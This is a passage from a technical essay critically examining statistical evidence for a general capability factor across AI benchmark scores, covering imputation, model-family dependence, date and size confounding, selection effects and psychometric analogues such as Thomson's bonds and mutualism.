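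Filling gaps with the column mean lowers correlations instead, because the mean carries no information about the individual model's ability. In the same example, if the gaps fall independently in each column, the correlation drops to 0.30 and the first eigenvalue to 4.3. *BenchScope* used column means, but under 5% of its entries were missing. By the same calculation, that would lower a correlation of 0.50 only to about 0.48.

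Nearest-neighbour imputation also copies patterns that are due to chance or model family. If only 20 of 96 models have a coding score, and their coding and mathematics scores happen to correlate, the imputed scores will extend that chance correlation to the other 76. Imputation can exaggerate a family's profile because a model's nearest neighbours are often from the same family.

The reference data for parallel analysis should therefore go through the same process. The analyst can shuffle the observed scores within each column, leave the gaps where they are, and then apply the same transform and imputation before computing the eigenvalues. Keeping the gaps in place matters because evaluators often run new benchmarks only on recent models. If many of the models are related, the shuffling also has to account for model families.

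Epoch AI describes its comparison data as randomly generated and the same shape as the real data, but doesn't mention gaps or imputation. If the random tables were complete, the noise thresholds did not account for the way imputation extends chance patterns into the cells it fills. This matters little for the first component, which explains half the variance, but it does matter for the second, which Epoch AI called borderline. A proper reference for the second component would also need a simulated general factor, because the imputation uses that factor to choose neighbours and thereby removes specific variance.

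### How much related models have in common

The calculations above need a realistic value of ρ, and *AI Cartography* allows a rough estimate. It analysed 4,287 models submitted to the Open LLM Leaderboard by 13 March 2025, with scores on BBH, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, IFEval (instruction following) and the hardest level of MATH (competition mathematics).

One part of the study divided the variance in scores among four characteristics and their interactions. The characteristics were the benchmark, the architecture (the base model and its generation), the contributor (the submitting account and whether the model was still available) and the deployment type (such as chat tuning, merging or numerical precision). A characteristic interacts with the benchmark when its effect on scores differs between benchmarks.

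| Characteristic | Effect on all benchmarks | Interaction with benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Architecture | 4.2% | 2.9% |
| Deployment type | 1.9% | 4.9% |

The benchmark itself accounted for 43.1% of the variance, because some tests are harder than others. Combinations of the other characteristics made up another 15.7%, and 15.0% was residual. The paper emphasises that the contributor explains more of the variance than the architecture. This held at three levels of detail in the categories, but the 95% intervals overlap considerably, at 3% to 13% for the contributor and 2% to 10% for the architecture. The contributor label also reflects differences in training data, tuning and computing budget, so it isn't a measure of skill.

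Standardising the columns removes differences in average difficulty, which leaves 57% of the original variance. Two models share about 12% of this remaining variance on a benchmark if they have only the same architecture, 22% if they have only the same contributor, and 44% if they have both. These percentages are rough estimates of ρ because the study used unstandardised scores. At ρ = 0.44, 96 models in families of four would be equivalent to about 61 independent models. The shared variance would rise to 74% for models that also have the same deployment type, but few combinations of all the characteristics contain many models, and the paper advises against reading much into the individual higher-order terms.

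The same figures are evidence against the separable model. Under that model, relatives are equally alike on every benchmark, so the general effect should make up the same proportion of each row in the table. Instead, it makes up 70% for the contributor, 59% for the architecture and only 28% for the deployment type. Tuning evidently changes some scores and not others. Later in the study, using a chat template (a fixed format for conversations) was associated with much higher IFEval-specific ability and lower MuSR-specific ability.

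The first eigenvalue stays above the edge even with a very pessimistic count of the models, as in Zhu's table. If each of the 54 architecture families in the coarsest grouping of *AI Cartography* counted as one independent model, the edge for six benchmarks would rise from 1.08 to 1.78, but *BenchScope*'s results for the same leaderboard imply a first eigenvalue of about 4.5.

### Benchmark boundaries and reliability

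*AI Cartography* also tested how well benchmark labels describe the relationships between individual questions. It repeatedly drew a small set of questions from each benchmark and fitted six different factor structures to the answers. The comparative fit index measures how much better a structure fits than one in which no questions are related, and a value of at least 0.95 is conventionally considered a good fit. A structure with six independent factors, one for each benchmark, scored 0.34, and a structure with a single general factor scored 0.76. A bifactor model, which has a general factor and a separate uncorrelated factor for each benchmark, scored 0.84.

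The study then assigned questions to benchmarks at random and refitted the models. The bifactor model's index fell only to 0.80, so nearly half of its advantage over a single factor came from its extra parameters rather than from the real boundaries between benchmarks. Questions from different benchmarks also remained more closely related than any of the six structures predicted. Both results suggest that differently named benchmarks share overlap and common artefacts, so removing obvious duplicates from a suite will not make the remaining benchmarks independent.

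The bifactor model's reliabilities on held-out data show how little some benchmarks measure beyond the general factor.

| Factor | Reliability |
|---|---|
| General | 0.85 |
| IFEval | 0.68 |
| MATH | 0.62 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.29 |
| GPQA | 0.29 |
| MuSR | 0.29 |
| BBH | 0.25 |

BBH's factor had a reliability of 0.62 and MMLU-Pro's had 0.69 when the model had no general factor. Both fell when a general factor was added, so most of what each benchmark measured consistently was general. This is consistent with the correlation of 0.96 between them. These values come from small samples of questions, and the full benchmarks would be more reliable.

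The comparison of factor structures resampled the questions but not the models, and it did not adjust for related submissions, although the other two parts of the study do adjust for the contributor. Likelihood-ratio tests favored the bifactor model over a single factor in every sample, but with thousands of rows assumed to be independent, even a slight difference would be significant.

The paper's most prominent reliability figures concern the relation between scores and model size. Reliability is β²/(β²+τ²), where β is the average slope and τ² is the variance of the slope between conditions. It was 0.53 for the raw scores and 0.97 for the general factor. *AI Cartography* presents the general factor's slope as much more stable, but notes that the two figures are not directly interchangeable. For the raw scores, τ² includes differences between benchmarks, which a single general factor cannot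 have. Leaving out every term that involves the benchmark would alone raise 0.53 to about 0.70. The 0.97 mainly measures whether the slope stays the same when the sample of questions changes, so it does not show that size has the same effect in every model family.

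## Release date and model size as shared causes

Release date and size are relevant to every model in the table, whereas family links a model to only a few others. Newer and larger models tend to score higher on almost every benchmark, and this alone could produce a large first eigenvalue in a leaderboard covering several years of rapid progress.

### Factors from unrelated trends

Economists know an extreme version of this problem. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a new random step. Alexei Onatski and Chen Wang, in *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021), showed that a principal component analysis of many independent random walks appears to find a few strong factors, although the series have nothing in common. If the columns are centred but not standardised, component k takes a share of the variance equal to

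$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2},$$

which is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

A random walk returns slowly once it has wandered off, so slow swings make up most of its variance. If time runs from 0 to 1, a long walk with its mean subtracted is approximately

$$W(t)=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{\sqrt2\,Z_k}{\pi k}\cos(\pi k t),$$

where the $Z_k$ are independent standard normal numbers. Every walk is a mixture of the same cosines, and only the amplitudes $Z_k$ differ between walks. The variance of each term is proportional to 1/k², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, which gives the shares above. The first component follows the slowest cosine, which moves steadily from one extreme to the other and can easily pass for progress.

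Standardising the columns, as most benchmark studies do, lowers the first share to about 44% and raises the second to about 18%. The walks with the largest slow swings shrink the most.

The correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49 however long they run, about the same as with only five independent models. The first eigenvalue of twelve such walks averages between 5.3 and 6.6, even with 96 rows, where the nominal edge is 1.83. A permutation test does not correct for this either, because shuffling each column separately destroys the slow swings.

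The series need not be exact random walks. In *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables*, Hamilton, Ma and Xi (2022) point out that a series which keeps 99% of its deviation from one month to the next behaves very much like a random walk. To correct for this, they forecast each series from its own past and look for common factors in the forecast errors, which do not drift. Errors from longer forecasts overlap more, and in short samples this overlap can bring back spurious factors. Two-year forecasts worked well in their simulations with 50 years of data, but they recommend forecasting one year or one month ahead for shorter records.

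This method doesn't work directly on a leaderboard, because each model appears once and has no past scores. The nearest equivalent would be to analyse the gains between successive versions of a model. If releases with unusually large gains in mathematics also tend to have unusually large gains in coding, a steady upward trend in both can't be the reason.

### A trend that every benchmark shares

Benchmark tables only partly match the random-walk case. Their rows have dates, and scores drift. But there are usually only five to twenty benchmarks, and the 1/k² shares are limits as the number of columns grows. Neighbouring rows are also nearly equal in a random walk, but they can be very different in a benchmark table because models are released irregularly and strong and weak ones come out in the same month.

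The signs of the loadings differ more clearly. Independent walks are as likely to fall as to rise, so their loadings on the first component should be a mix of positive and negative. All twelve would have the same sign in only about one table in 2,000. Benchmark scores nearly all rise with time, and their loadings on the first component are usually all positive.

Tables of individual tasks come closer to the random-walk case. *BenchScope* analyzed the results of 134 software agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to repair real code. The first component was almost identical to the overall success rate. Given a random agent from 2025 or later and a random earlier one, scores on the second component correctly identified the later agent 97% of the time. *BenchScope* attributes this to a change in how agents navigate code. But a component could also track date if the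 difficulty of different tasks drifted separately, with no common skill behind the changes.

Whole benchmarks are better described by a single shared trend, which is the one-factor model with release date as the factor. If release date accounted for half of each benchmark's variance, it alone would give twelve benchmarks a first eigenvalue of 6.5. Such a factor is not spurious in Onatski and Wang's sense, since it would appear again with the same signs in a new sample of models from the same years. However, it is unclear whether it should be called a capability.

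The usual check is to regress each benchmark on date or size and analyse the residuals. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at r and date explains a share b² of each one's variance, the correlation between residuals is

$$r'=\frac{r-b^2}{1-b^2}.$$

Removing a strong release-date trend can change the correlation between benchmarks only slightly, because it reduces their variances as well as their covariance. If benchmarks correlate at r = 0.79 and date explains 40% of the variance in each (b² = 0.4), the residuals still correlate at 0.65. Date would have to explain 79% of every benchmark's variance for the correlation to vanish.

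### What remains after removing date or size

Zhu found that release date explains about half the variance in scores on the leading factor (50.5% with a logistic curve, 47.7% with a straight line). After a linear adjustment for date, that factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15 that the analysis plan required. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop or one twice as large.

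The drop also depends on the sample. It was 24.1 points with one row per base model and 16.5 points for the 58 models with known training compute. When Zhu adjusted those 58 models for compute as well as date, the drop shrank to 9.3 points. Zhu suggests that the two predictors split the variance they share. This can affect the regression coefficients, but it can't explain the smaller drop, because regressing on both predictors always removes at least as much variance as regressing on date alone. The first factor's share also depends on how much the adjustment shrinks the other two factors, so it is a poor measure of how much date matters.

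The first eigenvalue after adjustment is more informative. Zhu does not report it, but a lower limit can be calculated. If date explains half the variance of the first component, the same composite still has a variance of about 4.8 after adjustment, and re-standardising the residuals can only raise the first eigenvalue above that. If date affects the benchmarks only through this component, the eigenvalue would be about 8. Both values are far above 1.79, the 95% point for noise.

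Kearns adjusted for size instead. For each of the 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, he fitted a curve relating accuracy to the logarithm of the number of parameters, with a lower limit at the accuracy of random guessing. The curves explained between 12% of the variance (on a puzzle about who is telling the truth) and 52% (on choosing a humorous change to a name). Correlating the residuals instead of the accuracies lowered the mean correlation from 0.64 to 0.48 and the first eigenvalue from 11.70 to 9.34. By the formula above, the mean correlation would fall by this much if size explained about 31% of the variance in each subtask, which is within the range found from the curves.

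Krakauer removed a linear release-date trend from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. The trend explained from 47% of the variance on GSM8K to 72% on GPQA Diamond, yet all ten correlations between the residuals were positive, with a mean of 0.71. Krakauer compares this with a mean of 0.82 before adjustment, but that figure comes from a different set of eight benchmarks. For the same five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue before adjustment implies a mean correlation of about 0.87.

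In the table, asterisks mark values calculated from other reported results. The noise level for Zhu and Krakauer is the 95% point of random or permuted data, and for Kearns it is the Marchenko-Pastur edge.

| Study | Variable removed | Mean correlation | First eigenvalue | Noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Release date | 0.79 (rank) to about 0.63* | 9.53 to about 8* | 1.79 |
| Kearns | Parameter count | 0.64 to 0.48 (both rank) | 11.70 to 9.34 | 1.14 |
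| Krakauer | Release date | 0.87* to 0.71 | 4.50 to 3.85* | 2.06 |

A cruder way to hold date roughly constant is to compare only models released within a few months of each other. Krakauer had seven models from April to September 2024 with scores on all five benchmarks. The first eigenvalue of their correlation matrix was 3.87, against a 95th percentile of 2.91 for permuted data. Seven models are very few, but the result agrees with the adjustments. A shared calendar trend accounts for part of the correlation between benchmarks, but a large part remains after removing it.

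### Is the general factor only size?

Kearns goes further and concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for scale. His main evidence is that size accounts for 47% of the variance in the dominant factor's scores, which is a close relation but leaves more than half the variance unexplained. Ilić and Gignac's general factor correlated at about 0.6 with parameter count, so size accounted for only about 36% of its variance.

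He also argues that the dominant factor disappears from a model that includes size. In an ordinary factor analysis of the raw scores, one factor carried 72% of the common variance. In his own model, the three largest factors carried 41%, 36% and 14%. He writes that including size "shows this factor to be illusory".

But Kearns's model includes size and applies a logit transform that allows for guessing, and the ordinary analysis does neither. When he fitted a model with the transform but without size, the three largest factors carried 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same shares as with size included. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the transform, or because the rotation afterwards divided the general variance differently.

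Zhu chose the 15-point threshold after misreading Kearns as reporting that a correction for scale lowered the first factor's share from 72% to 41%. Zhu later acknowledged the mistake but kept the threshold because the plan had fixed it in advance. Missing it by a tenth of a point therefore means little.

### The case for and against adjusting

Whether to adjust for release date and model size depends on how they affect the scores. They might raise scores without raising any shared capability. A newer model is more likely to have seen a benchmark's questions during training, and its developers have had longer to work on the benchmarks that customers look at. Scores on different benchmarks could then rise together for separate reasons. In that case, date would be a confounder, an outside cause of both scores that makes them look related, and adjusting for it would be right.

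On the other hand, better training methods and larger networks might produce a capability that raises all the scores. Date and size would then affect the scores through that capability, and adjusting for them would remove part of the shared factor that the analysis is meant to detect. If size completely determined capability, adjusting for it would leave no common factor, even though a single capability produced every score.

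Zhu and Kearns both recognise this difficulty. Zhu writes that the adjustment "does not treat time as noise", because newer models bring real improvements in data, algorithms and training. Kearns treats size as an upstream influence on capabilities but says his observational data give no rigorous basis for a causal claim.

The same issue arises with school tests. In a sample of children aged six to sixteen, scores on arithmetic, vocabulary and drawing would all correlate strongly because older children do better on all three. Psychologists remove the correlation due to age by comparing each child with others of the same age. The adjusted score measures only that comparison, so using it doesn't imply that ten years of growing up had no effect on ability.

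An adjusted factor for language models similarly measures how good a model is for its date or size. Zhu notes that this is the relevant comparison for a buyer choosing between current models. It is less relevant to forecasting how capable models will be in two years, because the adjustment removes the trend being forecast.

A factor that remains after adjusting for release date may largely reflect resources rather than a capability, because models released in the same month differ greatly in size and training budget. Adjusting for size has a similar limit, since models of equal size still differ in the amount and quality of their training data. Even in Epoch AI's "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability separately, a well-funded developer could improve more abilities than a poorer competitor in the same month. The residual scores would then correlate, although no single ability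 connected them.

The adjustments are also imperfect. Zhu removed only a straight-line trend, although the logistic curve fitted slightly better. More seriously, date and parameter count are only rough measures of the techniques available to a developer and the resources spent, so adjusting for them removes only part of the influence of those techniques and resources. If date and size are confounders, the residual correlation can therefore be too high, but it can be too low if they affect scores through capability.

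### A correlation that changes sign

The choice of models can matter more than the choice of adjustment. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, *BenchScope* found a rank correlation of about +0.5 between MATH and MuSR across all 4,576 models. Among the 188 models with public scores on every subtask, the correlation was −0.635, with a 95% interval from −0.714 to −0.540. All fifteen benchmark pairs were positively correlated in the full population, but six had significantly negative correlations in the subset.

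The introduction to *BenchScope* describes the reversal as "a Simpson's paradox driven by model size as a confounder". In a Simpson's paradox, an association within groups reverses when the groups are pooled. The paper's partial correlations don't support that explanation. After controlling for size, the correlation was −0.625 in the subset and +0.32 among the 3,502 leaderboard models with known parameter counts. Size accounts for some of the positive correlation in the full population, but controlling for it doesn't change the sign of either correlation.

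A partial correlation assumes roughly the same relation at every size, so it doesn't completely rule out size as an explanation. Of the 188 models, 111 have between 14 and 35 billion parameters, and among these the correlation was −0.682. The subset's unusual mix of sizes could explain the reversal if the correlation across all the leaderboard's models in that range were similar, but if it were positive, the way the subset was chosen would be the likelier cause. *BenchScope* says the subset over-represents well-known models and mentions selection and training style as possible influences.

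The reversal has practical consequences for a one-number summary. *BenchScope* proves that if two benchmarks correlate at ρ, no positively weighted composite of the two can have a correlation above

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}$$

with both of them. The limit is 0.87 when ρ is 0.5 and only 0.43 when ρ is −0.635. An average of MATH and MuSR is therefore a good summary of both for the leaderboard as a whole and a poor one for those 188 models.

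### Why the top half looks more varied

*The Evaluation Blind Spot* reports a similar but smaller effect. It compares the participation ratio for all the models on a leaderboard with the ratio for the half with the highest mean scores. The ratio was higher for the top half every time, which the paper interprets as more dimensions becoming visible once the general factor is less dominant.

Some rise in the participation ratio is inevitable because the models were selected on their mean score. Keeping the top half of a normal distribution reduces its variance to 1−2/π, or 36%, of the original. If all the benchmarks correlate equally, the mean score is the first principal component, so selection cuts the first eigenvalue by almost two thirds before re-standardising. Composites uncorrelated with the mean keep all their variance, so the participation ratio rises even if capability relates to scores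 in exactly the same way for strong and weak models.

The last column of the table shows the result of this calculation for each leaderboard. The calculation assumes normally distributed scores and uses the correlation that reproduces the ratio for all models. The extended suite adds six older benchmarks to the Open LLM Leaderboard's six. LiveBench is a separate suite that covers areas such as coding and language.

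| Suite | Benchmarks | Models, all and top half | Ratio, all models | Ratio, top half | Top half, selection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 6 | 458 and 229 | 1.88 | 2.86 | 3.5 |
| Extended suite | 12 | 295 and 148 | 2.11 | 4.80 | 4.5 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37 and 19 | 2.63 | 4.74 | 5.2 |

In two of the three cases, selection alone predicts a larger rise than the one observed, and in the third it predicts nearly all of the observed rise. It also predicts too high a ratio for the top tenth of 4,576 models, 5.1 compared with the observed 3.94. These results are therefore not evidence that strong models' abilities are structured differently. They still matter to someone comparing strong models, because a single score separates those models less well, whatever the reason.

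Controlling for the logarithm of parameter count raised the ratio for the top half of the extended suite only from 4.80 to 5.11. Selecting the top half had already removed much of the variation in overall performance, leaving less for model size to account for.

Selection of this kind cannot explain the correlation of −0.635 between MATH and MuSR. Even if all the models had the same average on six equally related benchmarks, each pair would correlate at only −0.2. Some more specific cause must make scores on these two benchmarks tend to move in opposite directions in that subset.

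*BenchScope* also sorted all 4,576 models by average score and calculated the participation ratio in overlapping windows of 500 models. The ratio fell from 2.65 among the weakest models to 1.40 in the upper middle, then recovered to 2.52 among the strongest. The paper interprets the fall as scores becoming more positively correlated among stronger models.

That is hard to reconcile with the method. A window of 500 in the upper middle contains only about 1% of the variance in the average score. When the average barely changes from model to model, a high score on one benchmark has to come with lower scores on others. Under these conditions, a ratio of 1.40 probably reflects one dominant trade-off between benchmarks and has little to do with a general factor.

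### Krakauer's rise and fall of the general factor

Krakauer makes the strongest claim about change over time, but the fall in the first component's share from 92% to 64% depends on a last period with only four models. He also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88 for that period and takes it as a hint of a second factor. That value can't be on the usual scale, where the eigenvalues for four benchmarks sum to 4, because a first component with a 64% share would leave only 1.44 for the other three combined.

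The discrepancy comes from how he standardised the scores. He divided by a standard deviation calculated with n, then computed the matrix with n−1, which multiplies every eigenvalue by n/(n−1). With four models, the eigenvalues sum to 16/3 instead of 4. Undoing this by multiplying 1.88 by 3/4 gives 1.41. His appendix confirms the pattern, listing second eigenvalues of 0.24 and 0.42 for the two middle periods, where the main table has 0.28 and 0.49.

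A second eigenvalue of 1.41 is unremarkable. In Krakauer's permuted data, the 95th percentile of the second eigenvalue for four benchmarks was 1.30 with 22 models, 1.48 with eight and 1.51 with seven, and it should be even higher with four models. The correction also lowers the second eigenvalue of the earliest period from 1.24 to 0.83, below Kaiser's cutoff of 1. Krakauer says that four models are too few to confirm a second factor.

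He considers the earlier decline better supported. On five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% in the period ending in March 2024 to 77% in the following six months. He argues that the drop must reflect real divergence between models because there is almost no time trend within six months. But the first period lasted a year, and he estimates that MATH scores rose by 34 points a year, so part of the 92% could come from the trend.

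Sampling error is also large, because each period has only seven models with all five scores. If every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.8 in both periods, the difference between the two shares would have a standard deviation of roughly 12 points. The observed difference of 15 points is not much larger.

Krakauer also added the models one at a time in order of release, recalculated the first component's share at each step, and tested the resulting series for a change in level. The test gave p = 0.004, but it compared the series with random reorderings of itself, and neighbouring values are bound to be similar because they share all but one of their models. Almost any series built this way would look significant, for much the same reason that random walks appear to share factors. Krakauer mentions the overlap as a caveat. The share barely changed, peaking at 95.5% and ending at 93.3%.

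The component's direction was also stable. It rotated by 6.4° when DeepSeek V3 entered the table, which Krakauer calls the most consequential result, but the squared overlap between the old and new directions is still 0.99. Removing that one model from the full table rotates the direction by 5.6°, so a single unusual row accounts for most of the rotation.

His evidence for specialisation is mixed. After he subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with a mean of −0.24 across all ten. He interprets the negative values as trade-offs, such as between knowledge and coding. But the first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it leaves residuals that nearly sum to zero for each model. Five such residuals must have a mean correlation of about −0.25, even without any trade-offs between skills.

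The date-adjusted correlations are better evidence because the adjustment does not force them to be negative. GSM8K correlated at 0.90 with HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and MATH correlated at 0.86 with GPQA Diamond. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlated at only 0.47. This suggests that easier procedural tasks and harder reasoning tasks form partly separate groups, although 19 models are too few to show whether the separation has grown over time.

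## From a statistical factor to a capability

The first factor in benchmark data is far too large to be noise, and much of it remains after adjusting for release date or model size. Its cause is still an open question. Psychologists have argued for over a century about the same pattern in human test scores, and several of their rival explanations apply to AI with little change.

### Why all the weights are positive

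If all the correlations are positive, the Perron-Frobenius theorem implies that all the weights in the first component are positive too. The signs of the weights are therefore no extra evidence for a general ability.

A composite with weights $v_j$ has variance

$$\sum_j v_j^2+2\sum_{j<k}r_{jk}v_jv_k,$$

and the first eigenvector makes this as large as possible while the squared weights sum to 1. Suppose some of its weights were positive and others negative. Replacing every weight with its absolute value would leave the squares unchanged and turn some negative products positive, so the variance would rise above its maximum, which is impossible. All the non-zero weights therefore have the same sign. No weight can be zero either. An eigenvector satisfies $\lambda_1v_j=\sum_k r_{jk}v_k$, and if $v_j$ were zero, the right-hand side would still be positive.

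The weights would all be positive even if every pair of benchmarks correlated at 0.01. In one of Krakauer's tables, HumanEval and MMLU-Pro correlate at only 0.04, but both must have positive weights because every correlation in the table is positive.

Similar weights are also weak evidence. By the same equation, the weights are equal whenever every benchmark has the same average correlation with the others. Krakauer's five weights run from 0.44 to 0.46, which shows that the benchmarks have similar average correlations but not what causes them.

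### Thomson's overlapping skills

Spearman inferred a common function from correlated tests. In 1916 the British psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to show that tests can produce the same pattern of correlations merely because what they draw on overlaps. *A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) traces this idea to its mature form, in which the mind contains many small independent "bonds". Thomson left open the nature of these bonds, which could be inherited traits, pieces of information or habits of thought.

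For AI, suppose there are N independent skills, each varying between models with variance 1. Benchmark j draws on each skill with probability $p_j$, and a model's score is the sum of its levels on the skills the benchmark uses. There are about $p_jN$ of these, so the score has variance $p_jN$. Two benchmarks have about $p_jp_kN$ skills in common, and this number is their covariance. Their correlation is therefore

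$$r_{jk}=\frac{p_jp_kN}{\sqrt{p_jN}\,\sqrt{p_kN}}=\sqrt{p_jp_k}.$$

If every benchmark draws on 79% of the skills, the correlations between benchmarks average 0.79. Twelve such benchmarks have a first eigenvalue of about 9.7, close to the 9.53 in Zhu's table. But there is no general ability in this example, since a model's level on one skill is unrelated to its level on any other.

The correlations have the form that the one-factor model predicts, with loadings of $\sqrt{p_j}$. Chance differences in overlap make them vary slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.011 for 1,000 skills. The sampling error of a correlation of 0.79 across 96 models is 0.038, which would hide that variation. *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) revived Thomson's model for human data, and *Measuring mental capacity* later called it "statistically indistinguishable"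 from Spearman's, although the two imply radically different accounts of how the brain works.

*The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) suggests looking at geometry instead of correlations. If one factor determined all the scores apart from noise, the models' expected scores would lie along a line. Thomson's model does not require this when there are more skills than benchmarks. Language models' expected scores do not seem to lie along a line. Ilić and Gignac's tests had a median reliability of 0.97 but a mean correlation of 0.73, so most of what the tests did not share was something other than measurement error. However, the geometry rules out only a one-factor model without test-specific abilities, which few people would defend. Spearman's model also includes an ability specific to each test, so it does not predict a line either.

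Tredoux objects that Thomson's bonds are just general ability divided into pieces, since any bond can contribute to any test and $p_j$ acts as a loading. The algebra partly supports this, because the sum of all 1,000 skills correlates at √0.79, or 0.89, with every benchmark, just as a common factor would. The practical difference is that a developer could raise the scores by improving a single general ability, whereas improving any one of Thomson's thousand skills would hardly change a score.

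An overlap of 79% may seem implausibly large for, say, a mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* argues that some overlap is hard to avoid, because any two cognitive tests share some basic processes. Text benchmarks all require a model to understand the question and write an answer in an acceptable form. But shared skills produce correlations only if models differ in them, and most recent models do both well.

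In Thomson's model, a test loads highly on the general factor because it draws on many bonds, but critics have also pointed to very narrow tests with high loadings. Similarly, in the analysis of 156 AI models described earlier, GPQA Diamond loaded at 0.94 and Humanity's Last Exam at 0.77, although Humanity's Last Exam covers far more subjects. Under Thomson's model, squaring these loadings gives the share of skills each benchmark would need to draw on, 88% and 59%. This is only a mild difficulty for the model, because scores near the floor could also have lowered the loading for Humanity's Last Exam.

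Another criticism of Thomson's model is that some seemingly unrelated human tests correlate strongly, while closely related ones, such as repeating digits forwards and backwards, correlate only modestly. Kearns's data look more favourable to Thomson. His highest rank correlation, 0.93, was between two subtasks that both involve recalling attributes from a list, and his lowest, 0.11, was between judging statements about sports and working out who is lying. But any model with several factors would also predict that similar tasks correlate more, so this pattern doesn't specifically support Thomson's.

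### Skills that help each other

*A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) proposes an explanation in which the abilities start out uncorrelated and become correlated as they develop. It compares the mind to a lake. If lakes with clean water also tended to have more plants and more kinds of fish, a factor analysis would find a general factor of lake quality. Ecologists could explain this factor by how the species and the water affect each other, without a single hidden quality.

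Their model of these mutual benefits, which they call mutualism, is

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt}=a_ix_i\left(1-\frac{x_i}{K_i}\right)+a_i\sum_{j\ne i}\frac{M_{ij}x_jx_i}{K_i}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the level of cognitive process i, $a_i$ is its growth rate, and $K_i$ is the level it would reach on its own. The number $M_{ij}$ measures how much process j helps process i. For example, a better short-term memory helps a child develop better strategies, and better strategies let the child use memory more efficiently. Growth stops when

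$$x_i=K_i+\sum_{j\ne i}M_{ij}x_j.$$

Someone with an unusually high limit $K_i$ for one process therefore ends up with higher levels of the others too, so the final levels correlate even if the limits are independent.

Weak interactions can produce strong correlations. With twelve processes, independent limits of equal variance and the same value of M throughout, M = 0.077 is enough for every pair to correlate at 0.79. The average process then ends up at more than six times the level it would reach alone, and if M reached 1/11, or about 0.091, the levels would grow without bound. Correlations as high as those between AI benchmarks therefore require M to be fairly close to that value, which makes mutualism less convincing as their only cause.

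If development creates the correlations, as mutualism proposes, the general factor should become stronger during childhood. *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory* (2013) tested this in 5,200 people aged 2.5 to 90. The general factor strengthened only slightly up to about age ten, and much or all of the rise seemed to come from differences in the number of subtests given at each age. The paper concludes that the data failed to confirm mutualism, but notes important limitations.

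### The case for a general factor

Defenders of a general factor in human intelligence have two replies that don't depend on eigenvalues. One is that the factor predicts outcomes outside the tests. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists academic achievement, job performance, income, health and longevity. Tredoux complains that Thomson never addressed this predictive power. The other is that the factor recurs across test batteries. Krakauer cites work in which the general factors from independently constructed batteries, meant to measure different abilities, correlated above 0.95.

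Both facts are good evidence that the factor is not an accident of one set of tests, but much weaker evidence that it has a single cause. Suppose there are two suites of twelve benchmarks, and each benchmark draws on a random 79% of the same pool of independent skills. Models' average scores on the two suites will correlate at about 0.98. The averages will also predict success at any job that draws on the same pool.

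*Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* describes the underlying disagreement as one about the direction of causation. A "reflective" factor is a real attribute that causes the test scores, while a "formative" factor results from them, as a price index results from prices. A formative factor can be an excellent predictor, but there is no separate quantity behind it that anyone could improve directly.

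The reply about prediction is currently harder to make for AI. Zhu points out that tests using only a leaderboard's data do not establish whether its scores predict performance on realistic professional work, assessed independently of the benchmarks.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Epoch AI applies the question to AI development by describing two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, one ability raises every score. In the "contingent" world, developers pay for each ability separately, and their customers want all of them. Thomson's model falls between the two because its skills are separate but each affects most benchmarks.

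The history of AI contains examples of both. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned to predict ordinary web text and then did better than specialised systems at many language tasks.

For current models, Epoch AI takes the profile of Anthropic's Claude models as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model carries out long programming tasks, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. Coding ability therefore did not fully carry over to mathematics, but some of it may have, since the rivals used for comparison may have invested heavily in it.

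Epoch AI thinks developers' spending may be stronger evidence. Developers invest heavily in specialised data, including practice environments for particular industries, which would be an odd use of money if general training improved everything equally. But specialised training might also generalise well. A company could buy accounting data because accountants will pay for the product, then find that its model also gets better at law. Spending shows what developers expect to work, but the only way to tell whether specialised training generalises is to measure its effect on skills it didn't target.

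A more direct test would use a new benchmark that measures an unusual skill and was not in any model's training data. Scores on it should correlate with general capability from the start in the deep world, but more weakly in the contingent world until developers begin to work on that skill. Comparing models released before and after the benchmark's publication could reveal such a change. The result would not distinguish the deep world from Thomson's model, because an unusual benchmark could still draw on the same pool of skills.

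The test is difficult to run because outsiders don't know what developers put into training and can't tell what is unusual for a model. Epoch AI also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models do badly on them. If so, a collection of well-known new benchmarks would make capabilities look more separate than they are. Krakauer adds that language models learn from overlapping text and that developers optimise for known benchmarks. Either could produce correlations without a shared mechanism.

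Even in the contingent world, Epoch AI sees no obvious limit to how many skills developers could cover, given enough data and computing power.

### Predicting a benchmark left out of the analysis

If a single number contained everything that benchmarks have in common, using a model's other scores alongside that number should not improve the prediction of its score on a new benchmark. Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark from the other eleven, and three factors did slightly better than a plain average. Zhu re-estimated the factors for each split of the data, so the models being predicted did not influence the loadings.

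The gain of 0.037 reported earlier came from ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients. The squared error fell from about 0.22 to 0.19. Near-copies among the models don't explain the gain, because it was 0.038 with one row per base model. Seven of the other eight benchmarks also improved, and the average gain across all eight was 0.048, so the gain was not specific to economic work.

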